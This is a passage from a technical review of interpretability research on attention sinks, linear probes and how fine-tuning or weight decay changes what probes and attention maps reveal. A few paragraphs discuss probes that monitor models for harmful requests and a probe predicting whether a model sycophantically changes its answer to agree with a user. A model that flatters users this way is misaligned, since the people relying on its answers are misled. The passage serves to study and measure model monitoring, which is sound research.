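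Recent studies have measured attention sinks in several kinds of model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) used 300 short passages of English, mathematics and code. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) studied the translation model NLLB-200 translating English into four African languages. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and answer questions about it.

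| Model | What the study counts as a sink | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers 4–11 | The first token | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | The first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token with more than 5% of the attention | 60% |
| NLLB-200 | End-of-sentence and other special tokens, language tags, punctuation | 83–91% |
| Seven of ten vision-language models | Image tokens outside the queried object with at least 100 times an even share | 24–81% of attention within the image |

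The definitions differ too much to rank the models, and Oskin's is especially broad. But in every case, sinks take enough attention to dominate an average over heads. The share also varies by layer. In Mistral-7B it was 84% at layer 2 and between 35% and 39% at layers 0 and 13, so the same model's attention can look concentrated or diffuse depending on the layer chosen.

The three other vision-language models had sink shares of 12% or less. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models. Sinks held 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. Someone who compared their attention maps might conclude that one model attends to images more selectively, when much of the difference comes from the language model's sinks.

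In GPT-2, interventions show that the attention sink at the first token depends on position rather than meaning. When Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the token's content, its share of attention stayed at 56%. When they replaced its position signal with the second token's, the share fell to 2%. Other models form sinks without the components responsible in GPT-2, so a correction that works for one architecture may fail in another.

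### What happens to a map when sinks are filtered out

The simplest filter changes only the attention map. Mutisya and Mugane set the weights of all non-content tokens to zero and rescaled the others to add to 1. When the model received the correct translation so far, this filtering raised the cosine similarity between the average attention and an even spread from 36.7% to 70.7%. The apparent concentration was mostly attention to the end-of-sentence token, and attention to words was much more even.

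Filtering also widened the gap between two conditions, one in which the model continued from the correct translation and one in which it continued from its own output. In the second condition, the similarity was 28.7% before filtering and 53.8% after, and the gap grew from 8.0 to 16.9 points. Mutisya and Mugane present this as filtering revealing a hidden difference, but as a proportion of the higher score, the gap rose only from 22% to 24%. They also describe attention in the second condition as more diffuse, although it is more concentrated by their own measure.

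Rescaling can also make a head seem to select a word firmly when it may have added almost nothing to the residual stream. Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its weight on a sink and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on three words. Removing the sink and rescaling raises the words' weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues filtered inside the model. They found that image sinks have keys that point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that draws most attention. Copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave those tokens 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, which confirms that the key direction causes the effect. To remove a sink, they changed the part of its key that lies along this direction, $\hat{u}$, to the median for all image tokens:

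$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'}, \hat{u}\rangle\big)\,\hat{u}.$$

Four of the seven models with strong sinks use full attention, in which every token can attend to all earlier ones. In these four, the edit hardly affected the answers, shifting accuracy by at most three points, but it changed the attention maps substantially. Before the edit, the most attended image token never lay on the object the question was about. Afterwards, it did for 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model. The object ranked higher because the sinks above it had disappeared, not because it received more attention. Most of the attention those sinks had received went to the text sink.

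The three Gemma-4 models reacted differently. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, which often excludes the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. Removing them changed the models' output, markedly in the largest model, and did not make the attention map cleaner.

### Sinks that look alike

The problem is wider than Gemma-4. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied it in vision transformers in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. A sink appears on an attention map as a bright vertical stripe because tokens at almost every position attend to it. Fesser and colleagues showed that two different computations can produce the same stripe. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing, as in the usual explanation of sinks. In the other, which they call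 a broadcast, the value vector has ordinary length and the head adds multiples of the same vector to every token.

An attention map alone can't distinguish do-nothing sinks from broadcast sinks. To tell them apart, Fesser and colleagues compared the length of the sink's value vector with the lengths of other tokens' value vectors, and checked whether the updates at all positions pointed in one direction. In DINOv2-Giant, a large image model, do-nothing sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones.

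Interventions supported the distinction between do-nothing and broadcast sinks. Setting the value of a do-nothing sink to zero had little effect on the model's final vectors, whereas giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Setting the value of a broadcast sink to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with the sink value from another image had a much smaller effect, so these heads seem to broadcast largely the same vector for all images.

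A do-nothing sink still matters to the model. When Fesser and colleagues blocked attention to such sinks, the weight moved to other tokens and the final vectors changed substantially. Oskin found something similar in the two layers of Mistral-7B he tested, where spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off. Leaving a sink out of an attention map doesn't cause this disruption, because the model still attends to it.

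Changes in training can also replace one kind of sink with another. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates that let heads switch off. Do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Someone who only counted bright stripes in the attention maps would have seen more sinks, but not that the do-nothing kind had disappeared.

### What a map does show

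For a given input, an attention map narrows down which positions a head took information from directly. A position with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the head's output unless its value vector is exceptionally long. Information from that position may still reach the head indirectly, if an earlier layer copied it to a position the head does attend to.

Patterns that recur over many inputs can also suggest what a head does. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites work by Vig and Belinkov in which attention matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers of a language model. Such a match is a correlation, and it becomes stronger evidence when the pattern leads to a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour.

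Induction heads are the best-known example. Suppose a review contains "the kettle leaks" and later "the kettle" again. At the second "kettle", an induction head attends to "leaks", the token that followed the first "kettle", and makes the model more likely to write "leaks" next. The attention map shows a distinctive stripe wherever text repeats. If this reading of the map is right, removing the head should make the model worse at continuing repeated text.

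In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic removed the induction heads from small transformers without MLPs, and the models lost most of their ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

Oskin tested closely related heads in a larger model, Mistral-7B, by using them for prediction rather than by removing them. These copy heads attend to the earlier "kettle" itself. He used half of the novels to choose 16 of them and built a rule that predicts whatever followed the earlier occurrence they attend to. On the other half, the rule improved a simple forecast of the model's next token by more than any rule that ignored attention. Choosing the earlier occurrence from the text alone gave a little over half of that improvement. Similar rules built from heads that attend to the previous token or to near neighbours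 added almost nothing, even though those patterns are at least as regular on an attention map.

Attention to induction targets made up only 3.4% of non-sink attention in Mistral-7B. Very few heads specialised in one type of attention. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve types, such as attention to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one, and the most common type made up just 23% of non-sink attention in the median head. A label such as "copy head" therefore describes what a head does on some inputs, and a map from one of those inputs will make the head look more specialised than it is.

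## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Copies A and B started as the same pretrained model. Studies that compare a model before and after fine-tuning show how much ordinary fine-tuning changes probe scores and attention maps, and which choices besides the regularizer can make two copies differ.

### Where the probe reads the sentence

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa shares BERT's architecture but was trained on more data, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. The fine-tuning tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They then tested whether linear probes could detect, among other properties, whether two neighbouring words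 in a sentence had been swapped.

Such a probe needs one vector for the whole sentence. This can be the average over all token vectors or the vector of the first token, a special marker that the fine-tuned classifier also uses to make its decision. The choice between them is called pooling. The table gives the change in probe accuracy for swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

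| Model | Grammar task, first token | Grammar task, average | Sentiment task, first token | Sentiment task, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Probes on the first token's vector detected word order better after the models were fine-tuned on grammar. Most of that gain disappeared when the probes used the average of the sentence's token vectors instead. In nearly all cases, a probe on the original model's averaged vectors did at least as well as a first-token probe on the fine-tuned model. The original models already contained the information, spread across the sentence's tokens, and fine-tuning seems to have gathered some of it in the first token, which the classifier reads.

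The losses after training on sentiment occur with both kinds of vector, so pooling does not explain them. Mosbach and colleagues could not determine whether the models had lost the information or now encoded it in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

The team's five-point gap is about as large as the first-token gains in the table, and the team also probes a single token. If B's lead disappeared when the team probed an average over each review's tokens, the regularizer would have changed where sentiment information is concentrated without making sentiment easier to extract from the review as a whole.

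### How long the training ran

Fine-tuning datasets differ enormously in size, and Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) argue in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* that earlier comparisons mistook the effect of size for an effect of the task. They fine-tuned BERT for five passes over full datasets and over smaller samples, then trained a probe to detect swapped words. Before fine-tuning, the probe scores 83.2% at layer 12. The table shows the change from that score in percentage points.

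| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (364,000 examples) | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Entailment (393,000) | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| Sentiment (67,000) | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Grammar (8,500) | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |

Fine-tuning the model on 7,000 of the duplicate questions lowers the probe's score by less than six points, but fine-tuning it on all of them leaves the probe barely better than guessing.

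A larger dataset brings more varied examples but also more updates to the weights. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues held the number of updates fixed. One pass over all 364,000 question pairs takes as many updates as 52 passes over 7,000 of them. The probe scored 73.3% after one pass over the full set and 73.2% after 52 passes over the small one, compared with 54.1% after five passes over the full set. The number of updates therefore accounts for most of the drop in the probe's accuracy.

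The task still determines the direction of the change. Even when each task had 1,000 examples, the grammar task raised the score by five points while the others lowered it by about three. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models fine-tuned on equal amounts of data encode similar linguistic knowledge whatever the task. The researchers ran most of the experiments only once, though the probe scores they did repeat stayed within about one point.

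A and B were trained on the same data, but perhaps for different numbers of updates. Many teams keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, as Mehrafarin and colleagues did, and a regularizer can change when that score peaks. If A's score peaked after two passes over the data and B's after five, the three extra passes alone could produce a gap in probe accuracy. Comparing the copies after equal numbers of updates would show whether the extra passes caused the gap.

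### Which layers change

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion about what fine-tuning preserves. They fine-tuned BERT on entailment, answering questions about a passage, and parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which others). They then used small neural probes to predict linguistic labels for words and phrases. The scores are F1 values, and the last three columns show changes from the original model.

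| Property | Original BERT | After entailment | After question answering | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed changed scores by about 0.7 points, so several of these differences are no larger than chance variation. A BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the original across all properties.

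Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model on the same entailment dataset and found a loss of 19.5 points. The two results are compatible because the probes differ. One study trained small neural networks to predict the labels of particular words and phrases, and the other trained a linear classifier to detect whether a sentence's word order was intact. A claim that fine-tuning "preserves linguistic knowledge" therefore needs to specify the property and the probe.

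Probes can miss changes unrelated to the property they test for, so Merchant and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens, first in the original model and then in the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two lists of similarities is 1 if fine-tuning left all the relations between tokens unchanged. The method cannot detect a rotation applied equally to every vector, because it leaves the cosines unchanged.

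The lower layers hardly changed. After training on entailment, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model diverged at layers 4 and 5. Freezing layers during fine-tuning gave consistent results. Question-answering performance dropped clearly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped even when more layers could change.

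Fine-tuning changed the representations much more on text like the fine-tuning data than on sentences from Wikipedia. A difference in probing results between the original and fine-tuned models on product reviews may therefore shrink or disappear on other text, so one probing dataset cannot establish that the fine-tuned model is more interpretable overall.

### How the classes move apart

A probe score gives little information about how fine-tuning moved the activations. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examined the geometry directly. Its method groups examples with the same label into clusters so that the regions spanned by different clusters do not overlap. If each label has one cluster, a linear classifier can separate the labels. More clusters mean the labels are interleaved in a more complicated way.

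In the smallest BERT tested, separating parts of speech in the last layer took 3,936 clusters. After fine-tuning on that task it took only 20, yet the accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. The probe was flexible enough to handle the original, complicated arrangement, so its accuracy barely reflected how much simpler the arrangement had become.

In the standard-sized BERT, the labels for four of the five tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed their clusters apart. Zhou and Srikumar measured the width of the empty band between each pair of clusters and found that every label's distance to its nearest neighbour grew. They suggest this helps the classifier with new examples, because wider gaps allow more possible boundaries.

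They tested this idea by fine-tuning the model on one task and probing it for another. The probe classified prepositions by function, for instance whether "in" expresses a place or a time.

| Fine-tuning task | Average change in distance to the nearest label | Probe accuracy for preposition function (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| Preposition role, a similar task | +1.02 | 88.5 |
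| Part of speech | −1.68 | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, so training on it drew together the very examples that the probe had to tell apart.

The same mechanism could explain B's lead. Suppose staff mostly answer negative reviews. Training that separates reviews to answer from reviews to leave alone will then also separate negative reviews from positive ones. A regularizer that let this separation widen would raise the sentiment probe's accuracy even if B had learned nothing more about sentiment. Probing the reviews that B selects separately from those it leaves would reduce this effect.

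Fine-tuning also made the training examples less representative of the test set. In one small BERT, the correlation between part-of-speech label distances in the training set and those in the test set fell from 0.96 to 0.72. The team should therefore probe both copies on reviews that neither saw during fine-tuning.

### Attention before and after fine-tuning

Mosbach and colleagues suspected that changes in attention had helped to gather information at the first token. They measured how widely the first token spreads its attention using entropy,

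$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. Four equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17.

RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the grammar task in two versions, one with a classifier that read the first token and one with a classifier that read the average over all tokens. In the first version, the first token's attention became much more spread out in the last three layers. In the second, entropy, which measures this spread, changed little and fell in the last layer. A second measure, based on how much attention weight has to move and how far, also showed a larger change in the first version.

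Both cases used the same task, data and original model, so where the classifier read its input determined whether the maps became more diffuse. This difference does not make either version more interpretable. Unlike a classifier that reads the average over tokens, one that reads a single token needs that token to collect information from the whole sentence. The measurements also average over all heads and include attention sinks, so higher entropy could partly reflect less attention to a sink.

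Mehrafarin and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues that likewise found that fine-tuning BERT changes its attention mainly in the higher layers. They also cite a study by Zhao and Bethard in which training a model to find the scope of negations made its attention more sensitive to negation.

### Reusing an old probe or training a new one

All the probe scores so far come from new probes, trained separately on each model. A researcher can also train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Let $s(i \to j)$ be the score of a probe trained on model $i$ and tested on model $j$, with 0 for the original and 1 for the fine-tuned version. The two designs then measure

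$$\text{change in ease of extraction} = s(1 \to 1) - s(0 \to 0),$$

$$\text{transfer deficit} = s(1 \to 1) - s(0 \to 1).$$

A new probe can find the property wherever fine-tuning has put it. An old probe succeeds only if the property still lies roughly along the direction that it learned. These hypothetical accuracies for sentiment show how the results can combine:

| Old probe, original model | Old probe, fine-tuned model | New probe, fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
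|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | The old direction still works |
| 86% | 60% | 86% | Sentiment is as easy to extract, but along another direction |
| 86% | 60% | 60% | Sentiment is harder for a linear probe to extract |
| 86% | 86% | 91% | The old direction still works, and fine-tuning has added other clues |

In another experiment, Mosbach and colleagues attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned network and found that it predicted words less well, especially after fine-tuning on sentiment. That layer works like a reused probe. Its errors show that the upper layers no longer produce vectors in the form it was trained on, but a newly trained prediction layer might have recovered much of the lost performance.

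Anyone who monitors models with probes would like to keep using them when a new version arrives. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested such reuse with probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He trained them on four base models, which have had only pretraining, and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its stronger model R1.

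The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of this size does little harm because a probe can still separate the classes well with only part of the original distance between them. Suppose the mean scores of safe and unsafe prompts are three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.983 for normally distributed scores. If the difference between the classes rotates 30 degrees away from the probe's direction, 87% of it ($\cos 30^\circ$) remains along that direction. The classes are then 2.6 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is still 0.967. The real probes did better than this calculation suggests. In the reasoning models, they kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared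 with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone.

A large measured change in a representation is therefore weak evidence that a probe has stopped working. Tsatsos also built directions from labels unrelated to safety, and these rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. However, AUC does not change when all scores shift equally, so an old probe may still need a new threshold. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in the second set that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

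To compare how easily sentiment can be extracted from A and B, the team needs to train a new probe on each. A sentiment probe trained on the original model and applied to both would measure how much of the original arrangement each copy has kept. This test would favour a copy fine-tuned with a penalty on distance from the starting model, because its activations would stay closer to those on which the probe was trained.

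### Closer alignment without better transfer

If two models arrange their activations differently, a researcher can try to map one model's activations onto the other's before using a probe trained on one model on the other. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, did this for 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models. Most pairs combine models from different developers, so they are a harder case than a model and its fine-tuned version.

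They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and collected the centred activations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. For models of equal width, their main method then finds

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert^2.$$

The condition allows $R$ to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch them. The simplest probes, which use the difference between the class averages, transferred well for properties of the input. For harmful requests, the median AUC was 0.97 after transfer and 0.98 for probes trained on the receiving model.

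More flexible maps, including small neural networks, matched the activations on the unlabelled sentences more closely, but the probes they carried over performed worse. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps shrinking some directions more than others, which distorts the direction the probe needs. High overall similarity between two models' activations therefore does not guarantee that a particular property will carry over.

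The probe that worked best on one model did not always transfer best to another. On questions about common misconceptions, a change to the fitting method lowered a probe's AUC on the model it was fitted to from 0.93 to 0.87, but raised its AUC after transfer slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82.

Transfer was weaker when the label described the model's own behaviour. In one task, probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user. After transfer, the AUC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and that of the simpler probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because different models change their answers on different prompts, so the correct labels depend on the model. Similarly, each of the team's reviews has the same sentiment for both copies, but the copies select different reviews for their answers. A probe for A's selections might do badly on B for that reason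 alone.

### What a model represents and what it answers

None of these comparisons measures the readout, which is how later computation turns what a model represents into its answer. A simple case shows that what a model represents can differ from what its answer depends on. Let an activation be $h = (s, t)$, where $s$ is a review's sentiment and $t$ is its topic, and let the answer depend on the score $r \cdot h$ for some weights $r$.

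If fine-tuning changes the weights $r$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ and leaves $h$ unchanged, the model's answers reverse, but every probe on $h$ scores the same as before. If fine-tuning instead swaps the entries of $h$, so that $h' = (t, s)$, and changes the weights to $r' = (0, 1)$, the answers stay the same, but a probe from before fine-tuning that reads the first entry now reads the topic.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared representation and answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The models read German texts (short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries) and judged whether a person or an AI had written them.

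To put probes and answers on one scale, Laubrock used sensitivity, or $d'$, from the psychology of perception. It expresses how far apart the evidence for two classes lies, in standard deviations:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1. For the models' answers, the evidence is the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". A model that is biased towards answering "human" has lower evidence for every text, which leaves $d'$ unchanged. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tend to receive more evidence for "AI" than AI texts do.

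Probes found the information in every model, with median sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models made little use of it in their answers. Many answers were near chance, and some ordered the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The largest base-model value, 1.64 for Gemma 3 12B on the summaries, fell to 0.68 after post-training.

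Results varied a lot around the average. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type, but it fell with all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings in only 8 of them. The probes' success should be compared with that of a classifier that only counts words. That classifier reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, so the stylistic clues that the models failed to use were fairly ordinary.

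Laubrock then applied the probes trained on each model to the other model in its pair. At the positions of the text itself, the probes lost at most 0.15 $d'$ on average at any depth. The chats provide the better test of this, because most of the probes for summaries and newspaper segments were already at the maximum measurable score, which would hide a moderate loss. The largest loss on the chats was 0.16. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, average losses in the upper third of the network were 0.7 to 1.9. New probes at that position also did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one type of text.

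The team stored the activation at the last token of each review. If the copies compute their decision there, the gap between 91% and 86% was measured at the position that fine-tuning is most likely to reorganise. Probing earlier tokens too would help to distinguish a difference in how A and B represent the review from a difference in how they compute the decision.

### Locating the change

Laubrock used two interventions to look for the source of the change without relying on probes. Model stitching combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. It works without further adjustment here because both versions descend from the same weights. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers on textbook summaries for two 32-layer models, Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 2. The developers of both models also released the version that had gone through only the first, supervised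 stage of post-training.

| Version | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base model below, fine-tuned above | +0.59 (first 8 layers from base) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| Fine-tuned below, base model above | −0.50 (first 8 layers fine-tuned) | −0.48 (first 6) |

The lower layers determined the outcome, although earlier work on BERT had found the largest changes near the top. Evidently, a small change in early layers can alter what all the later ones compute. But some stitched models performed better or worse than both of the models they were built from, so the exact values do not reliably measure how much each layer contributes. On the chats, using the base model's lower layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using the same number of fine-tuned lower layers did not produce it.

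Laubrock applied activation patching to separate parts of the prompt, storing one model version's activations for a text at a given layer and inserting some of them into the other version as it processed the same text. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the text left its sensitivity near zero, at −0.11. Giving it those for the question after the text raised its sensitivity to +0.41, almost the base model's level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

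From the middle layers upwards, the change from fine-tuning lay in the positions that take information from the text. In the lower layers, the text's own activations carried part of the change in Apertus, up to layer 12, but none of it in OLMo 2. Probes had suggested that the text's representation stayed nearly the same in both models.

### When fine-tuning repairs the answers

Post-training had the opposite effect for a second judgment, in which the models had to decide whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. This test used new probes at the last position, and the highest measurable $d'$ was 4.54.

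| Model | Probe, base model | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training turned poor or even reversed answers into good ones in four models, but the probes showed almost no change. The evidence for the Gemma models is weaker because their base versions assigned only 18% to 32% of their probability to the two permitted answers, "True" and "False".

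Laubrock did detect the change with a different probe, trained on simple affirmative statements and applied to negated ones within the same model. In the base version of Apertus, the probe's $d'$ was −1.43, as if its output depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, $d'$ rose to +3.05. A probe trained directly on negated statements could find some direction that separated true from false ones in either version, so it did not reveal that fine-tuning had aligned the model's representations of negated and affirmative statements.

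Patching showed that the improvement came from different places in the two models. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how this model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation without any change to their weights. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement. Similar improvements in the answers came mainly from a changed representation in OLMo 2 and mainly from a changed readout in Apertus, while the new probes had perfect scores throughout.

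### Changing the readout on purpose

Comparisons of released models cannot establish which part of the training caused a change. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news article. In one condition the labels were correct, and in another they were random. These are the $d'$ values of the answers on new texts, averaged over three runs:

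| Texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels taught the model to use information that it already represented, and this generalized to textbook summaries but made its answers worse on the chats. A probe could still recover the chats' authorship about as well as before, with a $d'$ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model. But the clues that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in these chats, and the model kept interpreting them as it did for news.

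Training on random labels produced the reverse mismatch. Reused probes at the last position lost 0.86 $d'$ on the newspaper segments, compared with 0.22 after training on the conversations alone, so the representation there had changed considerably more. But the sensitivity of the answers was −0.06 in both cases. A regularizer could likewise change B's activations at the point of decision, and thus what a probe detects there, without affecting how well B chooses which reviews staff should answer.

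## Probe results across differently regularized models

A regularizer can change what probes find in a model even when nobody chose it for that purpose. Large-scale evidence comes from pretraining, where Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. At each step $t$, their optimizer first uses the gradient to move the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta'_t$. It then applies the decay:

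$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma_t \lambda\, \theta_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Developers commonly set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Han and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 on their smallest models and from 0 to 1 on the others.

Linear probes were trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles from each model's activation at the last token of the text. More weight decay generally led to higher probe accuracy at every layer. This held in all five groups of models, which differed in family, size and length of training, although a small increase in decay sometimes left accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly.

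Han and colleagues probed for the same kind of property as the team did, but they report no control tasks. Sentiment and news topics both depend heavily on vocabulary, so weight decay may only have made individual words easier to recognise. Measuring selectivity would help test this explanation.

Probe accuracy also tracked how well the models performed after fine-tuning, so the higher scores may be one sign of a model that adapts better in general. They don't simply reflect better text prediction, as these results for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters and long training show:

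| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56 |

The models with decay of 0.3 and 1.0 predicted text worse than the model with 0.1, but did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

Weight decay also had a much larger cumulative effect in these experiments than it would have had on A and B, which share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Over a whole training run, a weight with zero gradient would be multiplied by about $e^{-\lambda \sum_t \gamma_t}$. The shorter OLMo-2 runs took about 14,300 steps at learning rates of up to 0.0004, so a decay of 1.0 would shrink such a weight to about 4% of its starting size. In a typical fine-tuning run from the same paper, with about 4,300 steps at learning rates of up to 0.00001, the same decay would shrink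 it only to about 98%. Han and colleagues did vary weight decay during fine-tuning, but they measured task performance in those runs, not probe accuracy.

### What weight decay does inside a model

Han and colleagues also examined the matrices that produce attention scores. The score between two tokens depends on the product $W_{QK} = W_K^\top W_Q$ of a head's key and query matrices, and the rank of this product is the number of independent directions along which the head can compare tokens. Because trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, they counted how many of the largest singular values make up 95% of the total. In OLMo-2-1B, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved this number for $W_{QK}$, while the product of the value and output matrices stayed close to full rank. At the usual decay of 0.1, both products were close to full rank.

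Decay can lower the rank of a product of matrices, and the reason is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ matter only through their product $s = ab$. For a given $s$, the penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when the weights have equal size, and then it equals $2|s|$. Penalising the squares of the weights therefore penalises the absolute size of their product, which pushes small values to zero. The same argument applies to the singular values of matrices, so weak directions disappear. A head that compares tokens along fewer directions might be easier to analyse, but Han and colleagues didn't test that. They regard the effect of decay on adaptability as causal, since they varied only the decay, but describe lower rank and higher probe accuracy as correlational explanations for that effect.

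Weight decay can also reorganise a representation without changing probe accuracy at all. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrated this in a simulation where they knew the underlying variables $z$, two numbers between −1 and 1. They scrambled these numbers with a fixed nonlinear function and trained a small network to recover them through a final linear layer. Alongside ordinary probing, which predicts $z$ from the activations $f$, they used reverse prediction, which predicts the activations from $z$:

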